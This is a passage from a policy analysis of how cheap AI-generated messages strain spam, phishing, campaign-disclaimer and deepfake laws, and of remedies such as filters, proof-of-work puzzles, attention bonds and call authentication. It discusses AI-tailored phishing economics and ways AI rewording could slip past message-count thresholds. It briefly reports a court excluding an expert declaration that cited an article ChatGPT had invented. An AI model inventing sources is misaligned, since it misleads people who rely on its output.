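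The experiment does not show that tailoring caused the high click rate. The human experts sent their whole group one general invitation to join a research project, and it worked as well as the AI's individual messages. Each group had about 25 people, too few to detect moderate differences.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training. About 10 per cent of staff clicked on the AI's tailored emails, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic AI email and 4.1 per cent for a generic human one. The rate was 24.2 per cent when a security researcher spent seven minutes tailoring each email, though only 100 people were in that group.

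Tailoring probably raised the click rate by less than the near tripling the study reports. The tailored emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Among staff who did have public information, roughly 6 per cent clicked on generic emails, so tailoring seems to have less than doubled the rate. More information did not make tailoring more effective, as staff with the most extensive public profiles clicked on only 6.3 per cent of the tailored emails.

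But other features of the experiment would have lowered the click rates. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, notes that the staff had received security training and knew an exercise was coming. It also notes that the researchers used only simple models they could run themselves. Stronger models might close some of the gap with the human writer.

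The AI's emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. The human writer's emails took seven minutes each, which costs about $4 at the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues used ($34.55 an hour), or nearly $17 per click. Production cost (p in the formula c = p + d + e) used to make up almost the entire cost of a tailored email, so AI makes much more difference here than it does to postcards or television advertising.

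Older people were about as vulnerable as the university's staff. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, found that AI-written emails deceived 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers. A click is only the first step towards a theft, and none of these experiments measured how much money a fraudster could steal.

### Small campaigns with large losses

Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing because nobody had a reliable figure for fraud. With a click rate of 54 per cent, each email brings in about $1.72 on average. They estimated that each AI email takes five cents and a minute of someone's time.

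One study's conclusion that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable depends on a doubtful comparison. Its model counts 15 minutes of labour for every generic email, although a spammer writes one and sends it to millions of people. It also counts 30 minutes for each email from the human experts, who wrote a single text for their whole group of recipients.

The revenue estimate still helps determine which of the act's tiers a fraudster would reach first. The table shows how many emails it would take to gain $5,000. The two phishing rows use the assumptions above about successful frauds.

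| Campaign | Revenue per email | Emails needed to gain $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam, 2008 | $0.0000079 | 636 million |
| Tailored phishing, 10% click | $0.32 | 15,600 |
| Tailored phishing, 54% click | $1.72 | 2,900 |

The pharmacy spammer would pass every volume threshold long before gaining $5,000. Someone who sent 15,600 tailored emails over 30 days, about 520 a day, would stay below the higher volume thresholds, but the messages would still count as "multiple", so the gain would raise the maximum sentence to three years. If only 0.6 per cent of clicks succeeded, the low figure in Heiding and colleagues' model, the fraudster with a 10 per cent click rate would need about 61,000 emails. The fraudster would then pass the 30-day volume threshold unless they sent the emails over several months.

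The money tiers therefore become more useful as AI makes each message more effective. Unlike a spending threshold, they measure the result of the fraud, which is no smaller when the email costs little to write.

But the money tiers apply only to people who have sent "multiple" messages. If a fraudster sends tailored invoices to the finance departments of 40 companies and one pays $50,000, the gain is ten times the threshold, but 40 emails are too few for any offence under section 1037. The act's definition of commercial email may also exclude a message disguised as a note from a colleague. However, in 2007 a jury convicted Jeffrey Goodin under the act for emails disguised as messages from AOL's billing department.

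The fraudster would still be guilty of wire fraud. Robert M. Helfend, a criminal defence lawyer, explains that prosecutors must prove a scheme to defraud, an intent to defraud and the use of interstate electronic communications. They do not have to prove a minimum number of messages, and the maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The volume thresholds in CAN-SPAM therefore leave no large gap in the criminal law. However, prosecutors lose an easier charge in small cases, because section 1037 lets them rely on falsified headers and a message count without proving intent to defraud.

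The larger problem is finding the offenders. A botnet that sends a hundred million identical advertisements gives investigators plenty of evidence and a single target. If many fraudsters each sent a few hundred different emails, investigators would face many small cases, each about as much work to trace as the botnet.

### How much filters do

Congress wrote in the act's findings that federal legislation alone could not solve the problem of spam and that technological measures would be needed. The act also left internet providers free to refuse any email they chose.

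Spam continued after 2003. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2008 spammers sent more than 120 billion messages a day. The European consent rule did not stop Storm's spam from reaching Europe either, as France was one of the three countries with the most responses.

Filtering reduced how much of this email people saw. Mail servers accepted only about 24 per cent of Storm's pharmacy emails, partly because of lists of computers known to send spam. When the researchers directed some of the spam to their own test accounts, Gmail put about one message in 14,600 in the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760. These results come from one campaign, and many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter. Even so, filters at the large providers stopped nearly all of the spam, while there was little sign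 that the law deterred the senders, who were breaking it.

Filters also raise the sender's costs. Heiding and colleagues allowed about one cent per email for replacing domain names that filters had flagged. That is about 125 times the market price of botnet spam in 2008, so filters have restored some of the delivery cost (d) that email removed. This is partly due to the law, since its rules on opt-outs and accurate headers help providers distinguish legitimate companies from other senders.

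Private filters also block some legitimate email, and senders have little recourse when this happens. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail wrongly treated its fundraising emails as spam, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Because CAN-SPAM does not cover political messages, filters are the main limit on how many reach an inbox.

Tailored fraud is a harder test for filters. If f is the share of emails that get past the filter, and r now refers only to those emails, the formula becomes

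profit per message = f × r × v − c

At a 10 per cent click rate, a tailored email that reaches the inbox brings in about 32 cents and costs about four cents to write and send. The fraudster makes money unless the filter stops at least seven emails in eight. At a 54 per cent click rate, the filter would have to stop about 98 per cent of them to prevent a profit. A filter that blocked these emails at the rate Gmail blocked Storm's would make both campaigns unprofitable, but Storm's emails were much easier to recognise.

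The click rates above are weak evidence of how many tailored emails filters would stop. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their emails from its spam filter. Heiding and colleagues first tried ordinary spam for their control group, but email programs blocked it, so the researchers toned it down until it got through. The 12 per cent click rate therefore covers only spam that had passed the filters.

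Heiding and colleagues argue that AI makes filters that look for known wording obsolete, because every message can be different. This matters less for filters that judge the sender's record. Even before language models, Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008), in *Spam*, used an economic model to show that filters alone can increase the amount of spam if senders respond by sending several versions of each message, hoping one gets through. AI can write those versions at almost no cost.

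AI can also help defend against phishing. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how suspicious emails were, it flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails, including every one that human experts had written. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would be unusable in an office, yet it would have a 15 per cent chance of letting all 18 through.

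## Regulating reach or deception instead of political spending

When a small budget can reach a large audience, legislators can regulate reach directly by counting messages or viewers instead of dollars. They can also impose duties on candidates and parties regardless of how much they spend, or ban deceptive images and recordings regardless of what they cost to make. Such rules cover some of the cheap political speech that rules based on spending miss. But AI makes rules based on message counts easy to evade, most unpaid supporters fall outside the rules for candidates and parties, and federal judges have blocked deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana on free speech grounds.

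### Counting similar messages

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) already bases one disclaimer requirement on the number of emails sent. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, political committees must include a disclaimer when they send more than 500 "substantially similar" emails, whether or not the emails urge a vote. In *Sending Holiday Greetings* (2023), the FEC warns committee treasurers that seasonal greetings may need a disclaimer too.

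The regulation does not define "substantially similar" for email. The FEC's definition for paper mail (FindLaw, *Mass mailing*) covers letters that share substantially the same template or language and vary only in minor ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The definition for telephone calls (CustomsMobile, *Telephone bank*) uses the same words and dates from 2002, when personalising a letter usually meant inserting a name into a standard text.

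Suppose a registered committee has a file of 10,000 voters with their jobs, towns and main concerns. It has an AI model write each voter a separate email supporting one candidate, so a nurse reads about hospital staffing and a farmer about water rights. At three cents each, roughly what Czybik and colleagues spent per tailored phishing email, the mailing costs $300. If the committee had inserted names into a template, all 10,000 emails would have counted as similar. Whether the individually written emails also count as similar depends on what the FEC compares.

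| What the FEC compares | Largest group of similar emails | Disclaimer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, ignoring names and places | 1 | No |
| Main argument, if the model uses 25 equally often | 400 | No |
| Main argument, if the model uses 15 equally often | About 667 | Yes |
| Candidate supported | 10,000 | Yes |

An FEC lawyer could reasonably argue that the committee's instructions to the model are a template, but the committee could vary those instructions too, and nobody outside the committee would normally see them.

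*Campaign Related Mailings Sent at Public Expense*, a California rule, bars public agencies from sending more than 200 substantially similar items during an election. Two items are substantially similar if both urge the election or defeat of the same candidate or measure, whatever their wording, so rewording them with AI would not avoid the limit. The state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, once applied an older regulation to official newsletters. It compared the text of the items and treated them as similar only if they were identical apart from minor changes for personalisation. A sender could easily evade that test by using AI to reword each item.

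A test based on the candidate would also have gaps. It would miss the holiday greetings and 10,000 copies of an email that attacks a senator's record without urging a vote. The FEC could count emails as similar if they met either test. California's broad definition is also fairly safe because it restricts only agencies that spend public money. If a legislature applied that definition to everyone, it would cover a retired teacher who personally wrote to 201 former pupils about a school levy. The burden on registered committees is small because they only have to add a line saying who paid.

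The FEC could also drop the similarity test and count every email, as federal spam law does for its criminal penalties. A committee would then have to put disclaimers on its ordinary correspondence, but it could do that automatically.

None of these definitions stops senders from splitting a mailing. Because the duty begins at the 501st email, twenty committees could send 500 each and deliver 10,000 without a disclaimer. Unpaid volunteers could send any number, because the rule applies only to committees. To count the emails as one mailing, an enforcer would have to show that the senders were working together, and wording every email differently removes one of the more obvious clues.

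### Measuring the audience

Message counts are also a poor measure of reach, since many recipients never open the message. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses audience size instead, placing extra duties on online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

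AI does little to weaken this threshold, because rewording a million posts or spreading them over a thousand accounts does not change how many people use the platform. But the duties apply to the platform, not the person posting. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts on a very large platform has no duties under the 45 million threshold, although the platform may have to treat the network as a risk to an election. A service with 44 million users does not have that extra duty.

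A legislature could set an audience threshold, for example by requiring anyone whose political posts receive more than 50,000 views in a month to disclose who they are. The woman described earlier, who posts 5,000 AI-generated videos over a year, would receive about 83,000 views a month if her videos averaged 200 views each. If she used one account, she would have to disclose her identity. If she split the videos evenly among ten, each account would receive about 8,300 views a month, and she would appear to be below the threshold unless someone connected them.

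Speakers also have less control over how many people see a post than over how much they spend. A joke meant for friends can reach 50,000 viewers overnight, and the duty would then apply after its author had already posted it.

It is also unclear whether a rule based on reach should count a speaker's whole audience or only the people in the state that made the rule. *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026) describes two speakers who challenged a state deepfake law. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, had more than 20 million monthly viewers, but only about 10,000 monthly users in Hawaii. Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics, had about 7,500 followers on Facebook and 2,700 on Instagram. The website's worldwide audience was some two thousand times the size of hers, though their audiences within Hawaii may have been about the same size.

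### Rules for candidates and parties

British law requires some online political material to carry an imprint, which names the publisher and anyone they published it for, and gives their addresses. Under the Elections Act 2022, anyone who pays to advertise political material online must include one. Since November 2023, unpaid material about an election or referendum has also needed an imprint if it comes from a party, candidate, elected official or registered campaign group, or from someone acting on their behalf.

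A British candidate who posts 5,000 AI-generated campaign videos on a free account must put an imprint on each one, but a supporter who posts the same videos without being asked does not have to. The imprint rule also covers supporters who act on a candidate's behalf, though an enforcer may need their private messages with the candidate to prove that they did.

Spending still affects whether a group's unpaid posts need an imprint, because campaign groups outside the parties generally have to register only if they spend more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning before a general election. Suppose a group used to pay outside editors £30,000 for its videos and now pays £3,000 for AI tools. If it has no other campaign costs, it no longer has to register, and its unpaid posts no longer need an imprint.

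The EU's political advertising regulation, 2024/900, relies more heavily on payment. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have needed a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor, the amount paid and any targeting. The regulation mainly covers messages that someone is paid to prepare or distribute, but also a party's in-house work and organised advertising campaigns. It excludes opinions expressed in a personal capacity, so someone who posts thousands of AI videos alone and unpaid would probably fall outside it.

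Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, saying the regulation was unworkable. Campaigns there have since had to rely more on unpaid posts, which payment-based rules are least able to regulate.

One objection to rules that require a name is that they expose anonymous speakers, a concern the Supreme Court raised when it protected unsigned leaflets in *McIntyre*. The British rule largely avoids this problem for unpaid posts, because the candidates and parties it covers have already identified themselves to election officials. For the same reason, it does little to reveal who runs a network of unknown accounts.

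### The FEC and deceptive AI

Federal law already prohibits some deception in campaigns, no matter how much anyone spends on it. Candidates and their agents may not fraudulently claim to speak for an opponent or another party in a way that damages that opponent or party. Nobody may fraudulently claim to speak for a candidate or party to raise money.

In 2023, Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked the FEC to clarify that the law covers deliberately deceptive deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), the commissioners deadlocked in June on whether to invite comments. They accepted a second petition in August and received more than 2,000 comments.

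In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined to write a new regulation and issued guidance instead. The guidance, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), explains that the existing ban is "technology neutral" and applies equally to AI, forged signatures and altered documents. The commissioners approved it five to one, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a summary by the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves open whether a fake video of an opponent counts as speaking on the opponent's behalf.

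The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes a dispute over how the law applied to AI-generated images shared by Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign. The images showed Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a former government health official. Public Citizen cited them as evidence that candidates were already using deepfakes. The Republican National Committee replied that the law bans only impersonation, and that the DeSantis campaign had never claimed to act for Trump. The committee's reading fits the wording of the law better, since a false picture of someone is different from a false claim to represent them. An imitation of Trump's voice announcing a new policy would be a harder case.

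Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, thought that a new regulation would exceed the agency's authority and that the agency should first learn from individual cases. Ellen Weintraub, the vice chair, accepted that the agency's authority was limited but argued that it could still have explained what counts as misrepresentation and whether a disclaimer makes a difference. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, accused the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request" in the group's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*.

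The regulation Public Citizen wanted would not have covered most potential deceivers, though Weintraub was right that clearer guidance would have helped candidates. As the regulation's supporters acknowledged, the ban on damaging misrepresentation does not apply to independent political committees. The woman with 5,000 videos could make her senator appear to say invented words in every one without breaking this law, as long as she was not working for a candidate or raising money. Only Congress could extend the ban to her.

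### State deepfake laws in court

More than two dozen states have passed their own laws on political deepfakes. Courts had reached the following results on five of them by autumn 2026.

| Law | What it targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive audio or video likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Struck down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that fail to remove candidate deepfakes after users report them | Struck down, August 2025; state appealed |
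| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless distribution of deceptive media that could harm a candidate or change votes | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Minnesota section 609.771 | Knowingly sharing a deepfake near an election to harm a candidate or influence the result | Challengers denied an injunction; free speech claims undecided |
| Montana SB 25 | AI-generated campaign material that misrepresents a candidate | Blocked for two plaintiffs, September 2026 |

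Hawaii's law regulated deceptive political "advertisements" without requiring any spending. It defined an advertisement as almost any communication that identifies a candidate and supports or opposes them, including a free Instagram post or a text message to a friend. The law therefore applied to O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI-generated image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." She did not post it because she was unwilling to add the required label or risk prosecution.

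The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the fullest reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls had posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and later signed AB 2839. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

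Mendez agreed that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But AB 2839 punished fakes that harmed a candidate and allowed fakes that flattered one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. California compared the law to long-standing laws against fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the falsehood and suffered an actual injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm was reasonably likely. He also faulted the state for censoring deepfakes before trying less restrictive methods such as fact-checking.

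Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on similar grounds, finding that it "discriminates based on content and speaker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

The Montana case concerned printed flyers. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that a political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. Three of the candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator began an investigation. He later said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters let the committee's lawsuit continue and found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. Her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, former state legislator Dan Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order cleared the way for advertisements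 the committee and Bartel planned to use in the general election.

Minnesota's law has fared better in court, though for procedural reasons. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), written by lawyers for the challengers, recounts that a judge refused to block the law in January 2025. She found that it did not cover Kohls's videos because he had labelled them as parody, and that his fellow plaintiff, state legislator Mary Franson, had waited too long to sue over a law she had voted for in 2023. An appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026.

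Elon Musk's company X has also sued Minnesota over its deepfake law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge rejected X's argument that the law conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The ruling did not address X's free speech claim. A court struck down California's AB 2655 because of Section 230, but that law ordered platforms to remove posts, while Minnesota's makes it a crime to share them.

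### Satire and vague wording

The Hawaii and California laws both depended on whether a reasonable person would believe that the events shown were real. This test is difficult for satirists, who often make an absurd claim look believable. Readers have mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news, and fact-checkers have reviewed some of them.

States reply that satirists can publish whatever they like if they label it, but the labels were burdensome. Hawaii's had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and cite the source of any footage the maker had altered. Kohls's lawyers write in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that California's label would not have fitted on his video. Mendez ruled that the label would "kill the joke" and was an undue burden.

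A short caption beside the video would be easier to accept, but people can share the video without it. Kohls labeled his Harris video as parody, and Musk reposted it without the label. A legislature that wants labels to survive sharing would do better to start with a small mark inside the video, which would be harder to lose and would intrude less than the labels that California and Hawaii required.

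Vague laws pose a related problem, because people avoid lawful speech when they cannot tell what is illegal. According to Kohls's lawyers, California could not say whether his video broke its law. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, told the FEC that it would be just as hard to decide whether the picture of Trump hugging Fauci was meant to damage Trump, because the answer depends on what a viewer already thinks of both men.

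Public Citizen would punish only deliberate deception and exempt parody and campaigns that disclose their use of AI. The Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, two groups that support stronger election rules, added that a ban on electoral fraud would strengthen the values behind the First Amendment. Requiring proof of intent should protect honest satirists from punishment, but not from investigation. The Montana committee received official letters with a deadline to respond before the regulator dismissed the complaints.

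The disagreement is partly about timing. Mendez preferred fact-checking to censorship, and a defamation suit can compensate a candidate for a proven injury. Neither helps much if a convincing fake appears the night before the vote. Minnesota tried to show that true speech could not undo the damage from deepfakes, but the judge there excluded one of the state's two expert declarations because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented. States would benefit more from evidence on how quickly corrections reach voters, and whether they work, than from another broadly worded ban.

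A narrower law would have a better chance in court. It could cover only fakes that someone knowingly presents as real in the last days before an election, treat flattering and damaging fakes alike, and let only the person depicted sue. But it would still miss most AI persuasion. The deepfake laws concern what a recording or image shows, so they generally do not cover a chatbot that gives a voter false statistics in text. They also do not cover thousands of accurate messages from one hidden sender.

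### The evidence each rule needs

These rules require different evidence, much of which enforcers do not have.

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar messages | The text of every message, and who sent it | Senders and email providers; each recipient has only their own |
| Platform audience | Monthly users in the EU | The platform |
| Speaker's audience | Views of each account, and who controls it | The platform, though it may not know the real owner |
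| Speaker's status | A list of candidates, parties and registered groups, and any link to the account | Election officials have the list; the speaker or platform may know the link |
| Payment for placement | Invoices and payment records | The buyer and the platform |
| Deception | The recording, what really happened, and what the speaker knew | The public, the person depicted and the speaker, respectively |

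The evidence about the 10,000 emails is scattered. A voter who receives one cannot tell that 9,999 others exist. If 50 recipients complained, the FEC would have 50 different emails and would need the committee's records to establish the total. Checking the wording of every email against every other would take almost 50 million comparisons, which software can do quickly, but only after the agency has obtained the emails.

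Platforms hold much better records of their audiences, although they may disagree with regulators about whom to count. Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued that only about 30 million of its more than 83 million users counted toward the EU's 45 million threshold, because the rest had not used the part of its service that the law covers. It could not show which users had seen products from outside sellers, so in 2025 the EU's General Court allowed the European Commission to count them all.

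Deception is easier to investigate in one respect, because a candidate knows immediately that a recording of them is fake and can often prove it. But if an anonymous account posted the recording, investigators have to find out who controls the account before they can establish what that person knew or intended.

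## Charging senders or checking who they are

Engineers and regulators can try to restore the barrier that cheap messages removed, instead of looking for a better trigger. Some proposals require computing time or a payment for each message. This deters mass advertising that earns almost nothing per message, but it hardly affects fraud that earns a lot. Other proposals make senders identify themselves before they can use a network. Identity checks could help investigators find the fraudsters, but they also burden people who rarely call anyone.

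### Puzzles that take time to solve

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone who emails a stranger should first make their computer do some work. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes that work as proof that the sender spent perhaps ten seconds of computing time "just for me and just for this message."

The sender's email program feeds the message, both addresses and the date into a function that is moderately hard to compute, and attaches the answer to the email. The recipient's program checks the answer and can treat the email as spam if the answer is missing or wrong. Each answer works for only one recipient, so a spammer with a million recipients has to compute a million answers. If each answer takes ten seconds, a computer that used to send hundreds of thousands of emails a day could send only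 about 8,000.

Adam Back invented a simpler version, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of ones and zeros that nobody can predict without running the function. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, sets out the procedure, which for email works roughly as follows:

1. The sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and a number.
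2. It hashes the line and looks at whether the result begins with a required count of zeros, n.
3. If the result does not, the program changes the number and tries again.
4. When a line works, the program attaches it to the email.
5. The recipient's program confirms that the address is right, the date is recent and nobody has used the line before. It then hashes the line once to see the zeros for itself.

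Each binary digit of a hash is equally likely to be a one or a zero, so only one line in 2ⁿ produces a hash that starts with n zeros. Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?* that the sender can do little better than guess, which takes 2ⁿ attempts on average, while the recipient computes only one hash to check the result. If n is 20, the sender makes about a million attempts. Requiring one more zero doubles the sender's work and adds nothing to the recipient's, so the puzzle can get harder as computers get faster.

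The puzzle is harder on people with slow computers. Dwork and colleagues tried to design a fairer one, whose solving time depends on how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory, because memory speeds vary less than processor speeds. It took only about four times as long on a cheap television set-top box as on a fast workstation.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

The best-known criticism of these schemes is Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), which calculates how long a puzzle would have to take to stop spam and how many legitimate senders could still send their usual email.

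The calculation starts with a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day in hardware, electricity and internet access, and the spammer wants to make $1 a day in profit on top of that. Spammers at the time charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, so a machine had to send 40,000 emails a day to bring in $2. Requiring a 2.2-second puzzle for each email would hold the machine to about that number. But if puzzles made spam scarcer, the price might return to its earlier peak of 0.1 cents, and the machine would need to send only 2,000 emails a day. Keeping it below that number would require a puzzle of at least 43 seconds.

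Many spammers hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, and aimed to cut spam to 1 per cent of the volume of legitimate email. That target would limit each machine to 250 emails a day, so the puzzle for each email would have to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes, to solve.

Either limit would stop some legitimate senders, even though the average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Laurie and Clayton examined a day of records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and estimated that the two limits would stop 0.62 and 1.56 per cent of them from sending all their usual email. When they looked at single hours, they estimated that the puzzles would delay between 5 and 13 per cent of customers, because many people switch on a computer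 shortly before they use it, while spammers' machines run all night. These figures assume that mailing lists, about 40 per cent of legitimate email, would be exempt.

Several people replied that not every email needs the same puzzle. Adam Back pointed out that senders could solve a puzzle only the first time they write to someone. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, accepted that this might change the numbers but said it would bring many complications. Back was already using Hashcash more modestly, as evidence that an email was legitimate, so that filters would block fewer real messages. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed puzzles only for email that a filter finds suspicious.

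Debin Liu developed the fullest reply, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007). Under Liu's scheme, new senders and known spammers would have to solve a hard puzzle, while senders with a clean record would get an easy one. According to a security company Liu cites, about 30 per cent of email came from internet addresses that had not sent any before, and more than 95 per cent of that was malicious. Honest newcomers would therefore have to solve hard puzzles for less than 1.5 per cent of all email. This answers much of the complaint about legitimate senders, but the scheme relies mainly on the sender's record. A provider that can recognise returning senders and remember how they behaved could block the bad ones without using puzzles.

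John Levine, who writes about email policy, reported on CircleID that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made the puzzles unusable. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day per machine, even the six-minute puzzle costs a spammer only 0.4 cents per email. That would make advertising pills unprofitable, but under the assumptions used earlier for spam law, a tailored phishing email written by AI brings in about 32 cents if one recipient in ten clicks.

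### A price on each message

Charging money is simpler than charging computing time. Suppose a law or an email provider charges senders $0.001 per message, so that a million messages cost $1,000. With t for the charge, the earlier formula for a spammer's profit becomes

profit per message = r × v − c − t

where r × v is still the average revenue per message and c the marginal cost.

The pharmacy spam of 2008 brought in $7.86 per million emails. A charge of $1,000 per million would be about 127 times that revenue, so nobody would send such spam. A million tailored phishing emails would bring in about $320,000, and the same charge would take 0.3 per cent of that. In practice, a fraudster would send far fewer. Gaining $5,000 would take 15,600 emails, and the charge on those would be $15.60.

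Raising the charge enough to stop the fraud would make ordinary email unaffordable. The fraudster earns 32 cents per email and spends about four, so the charge would have to be at least 28 cents. Someone who sent 60 emails a day would then pay $16.80 daily. Laurie and Clayton estimated in a 2004 talk that even a one-cent charge would have cost legitimate senders $91 billion a year.

A charge on telephone calls has similar limits. In the earlier example, a campaign with $10,000 could make about 11,000 calls with human callers at 90 cents each, or 100,000 with an AI agent at 10 cents. A charge of $0.001 per call would reduce the 100,000 calls to about 99,000. Reducing them to 11,000 would require a charge of 80 cents per call, and at that rate a clinic that phoned 100 patients a day with reminders would owe $80 a day. On social media, a charge of $0.001 per post would add $5 to the cost of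 the 5,000 AI-generated videos attacking a senator.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites an experiment in which people who had to pay postage on email sent fewer messages and chose their recipients more carefully. But recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. If these results hold more widely, a small charge would reduce volume without replacing the evidence of effort that a carefully written letter used to give.

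### Bonds that honest senders get back

Under a flat charge, the sender of a job offer pays as much as the sender of an advertisement for fake pills. Loder and colleagues propose an "attention bond" that would cost the advertiser more. Each recipient announces the deposit a stranger must make to email them. After reading the email, the recipient decides whether to keep the deposit or return it. People the recipient already knows pay nothing.

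A bond of size b costs the sender q × b on average, where q is the chance that the recipient keeps it. This chance is close to zero for a long-lost friend and may be close to one for a bulk advertiser. A bond can therefore be much larger than a flat charge without hurting honest senders. With a bond of $1, the phishing campaign that earns 32 cents per email would lose money if more than 28 per cent of recipients kept the bond. A more convincing campaign, in which 54 per cent of recipients click and each email brings in $1.72, would make a profit even if every recipient kept it.

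Loder and colleagues compared bonds with an imaginary perfect filter, which blocks exactly those emails the recipient would rather not read. Suppose an email is worth 50 cents to its sender and would waste 10 cents of the recipient's time. The perfect filter would block it. If the recipient instead accepts the email and keeps a 20-cent bond, the sender comes out 30 cents ahead and the recipient 10 cents ahead. A bond can therefore do better than a perfect filter, though in their model only under certain conditions. Recipients may also set their price too high, or feign interest in a subject to collect bonds from people who write about it.

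Levine raised more practical objections in his blog post *Attention Bonds* (2008). Criminals would set up fake banks to issue worthless bonds, or trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. PayPal, the largest online payment service, then handled about 500,000 payments a day, and bonds on one email in a hundred would have meant roughly a thousand times as many. A two-dollar deposit is small for an American but a large part of a week's spending money for someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who may not have a bank account.

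Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, added that hijacked computers might make attention bonds unworkable. A criminal who controls someone's computer may be able to spend the owner's money on bonds, much as spammers could use the owner's processor to solve puzzles.

Payment systems have improved much since 2008, so the number of transactions is a weaker objection now. Levine's last point has weakened less. Bonds need a reliable way to identify senders, or the money will go to and from the wrong people. Once email has that, he argued, services that track each sender's reputation can deal with spam more directly.

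### What call authentication proves

American phone companies already have a system called STIR/SHAKEN for checking part of a caller's identity. It addresses spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Under a 2019 law, the FCC required the system on internet-based phone networks by 30 June 2021, with extensions for some companies.

When a customer places a call, the company that puts it on the network attaches a digital signature. The signature covers the caller's number, the number called, the time and one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have a right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number. A C means only that the company can tell where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature to see which company signed the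 call and whether anyone has altered these details.

Even an A does not reveal the caller's name or show that the caller is honest, that the voice is human or that the recipient agreed to the call. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can get an A, because they have the right to use the number.

A valid signature can also carry a false statement. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom gave the wrong ratings to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire because it had not checked its customer properly. The system therefore depends on how carefully each phone company checks its customers, and a company that earns money from every call has a reason to check less carefully.

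Coverage is also incomplete. Older networks that do not use internet technology may be unable to pass the signature along, and foreign companies do not have to use the system. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) notes that 6,689 company filings claim at least partial use of STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 companies are on the official list of those authorised to sign calls. Some companies may be sharing credentials, and the FCC asked whether the system's rules allow that.

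### The FCC's proposals of 2026

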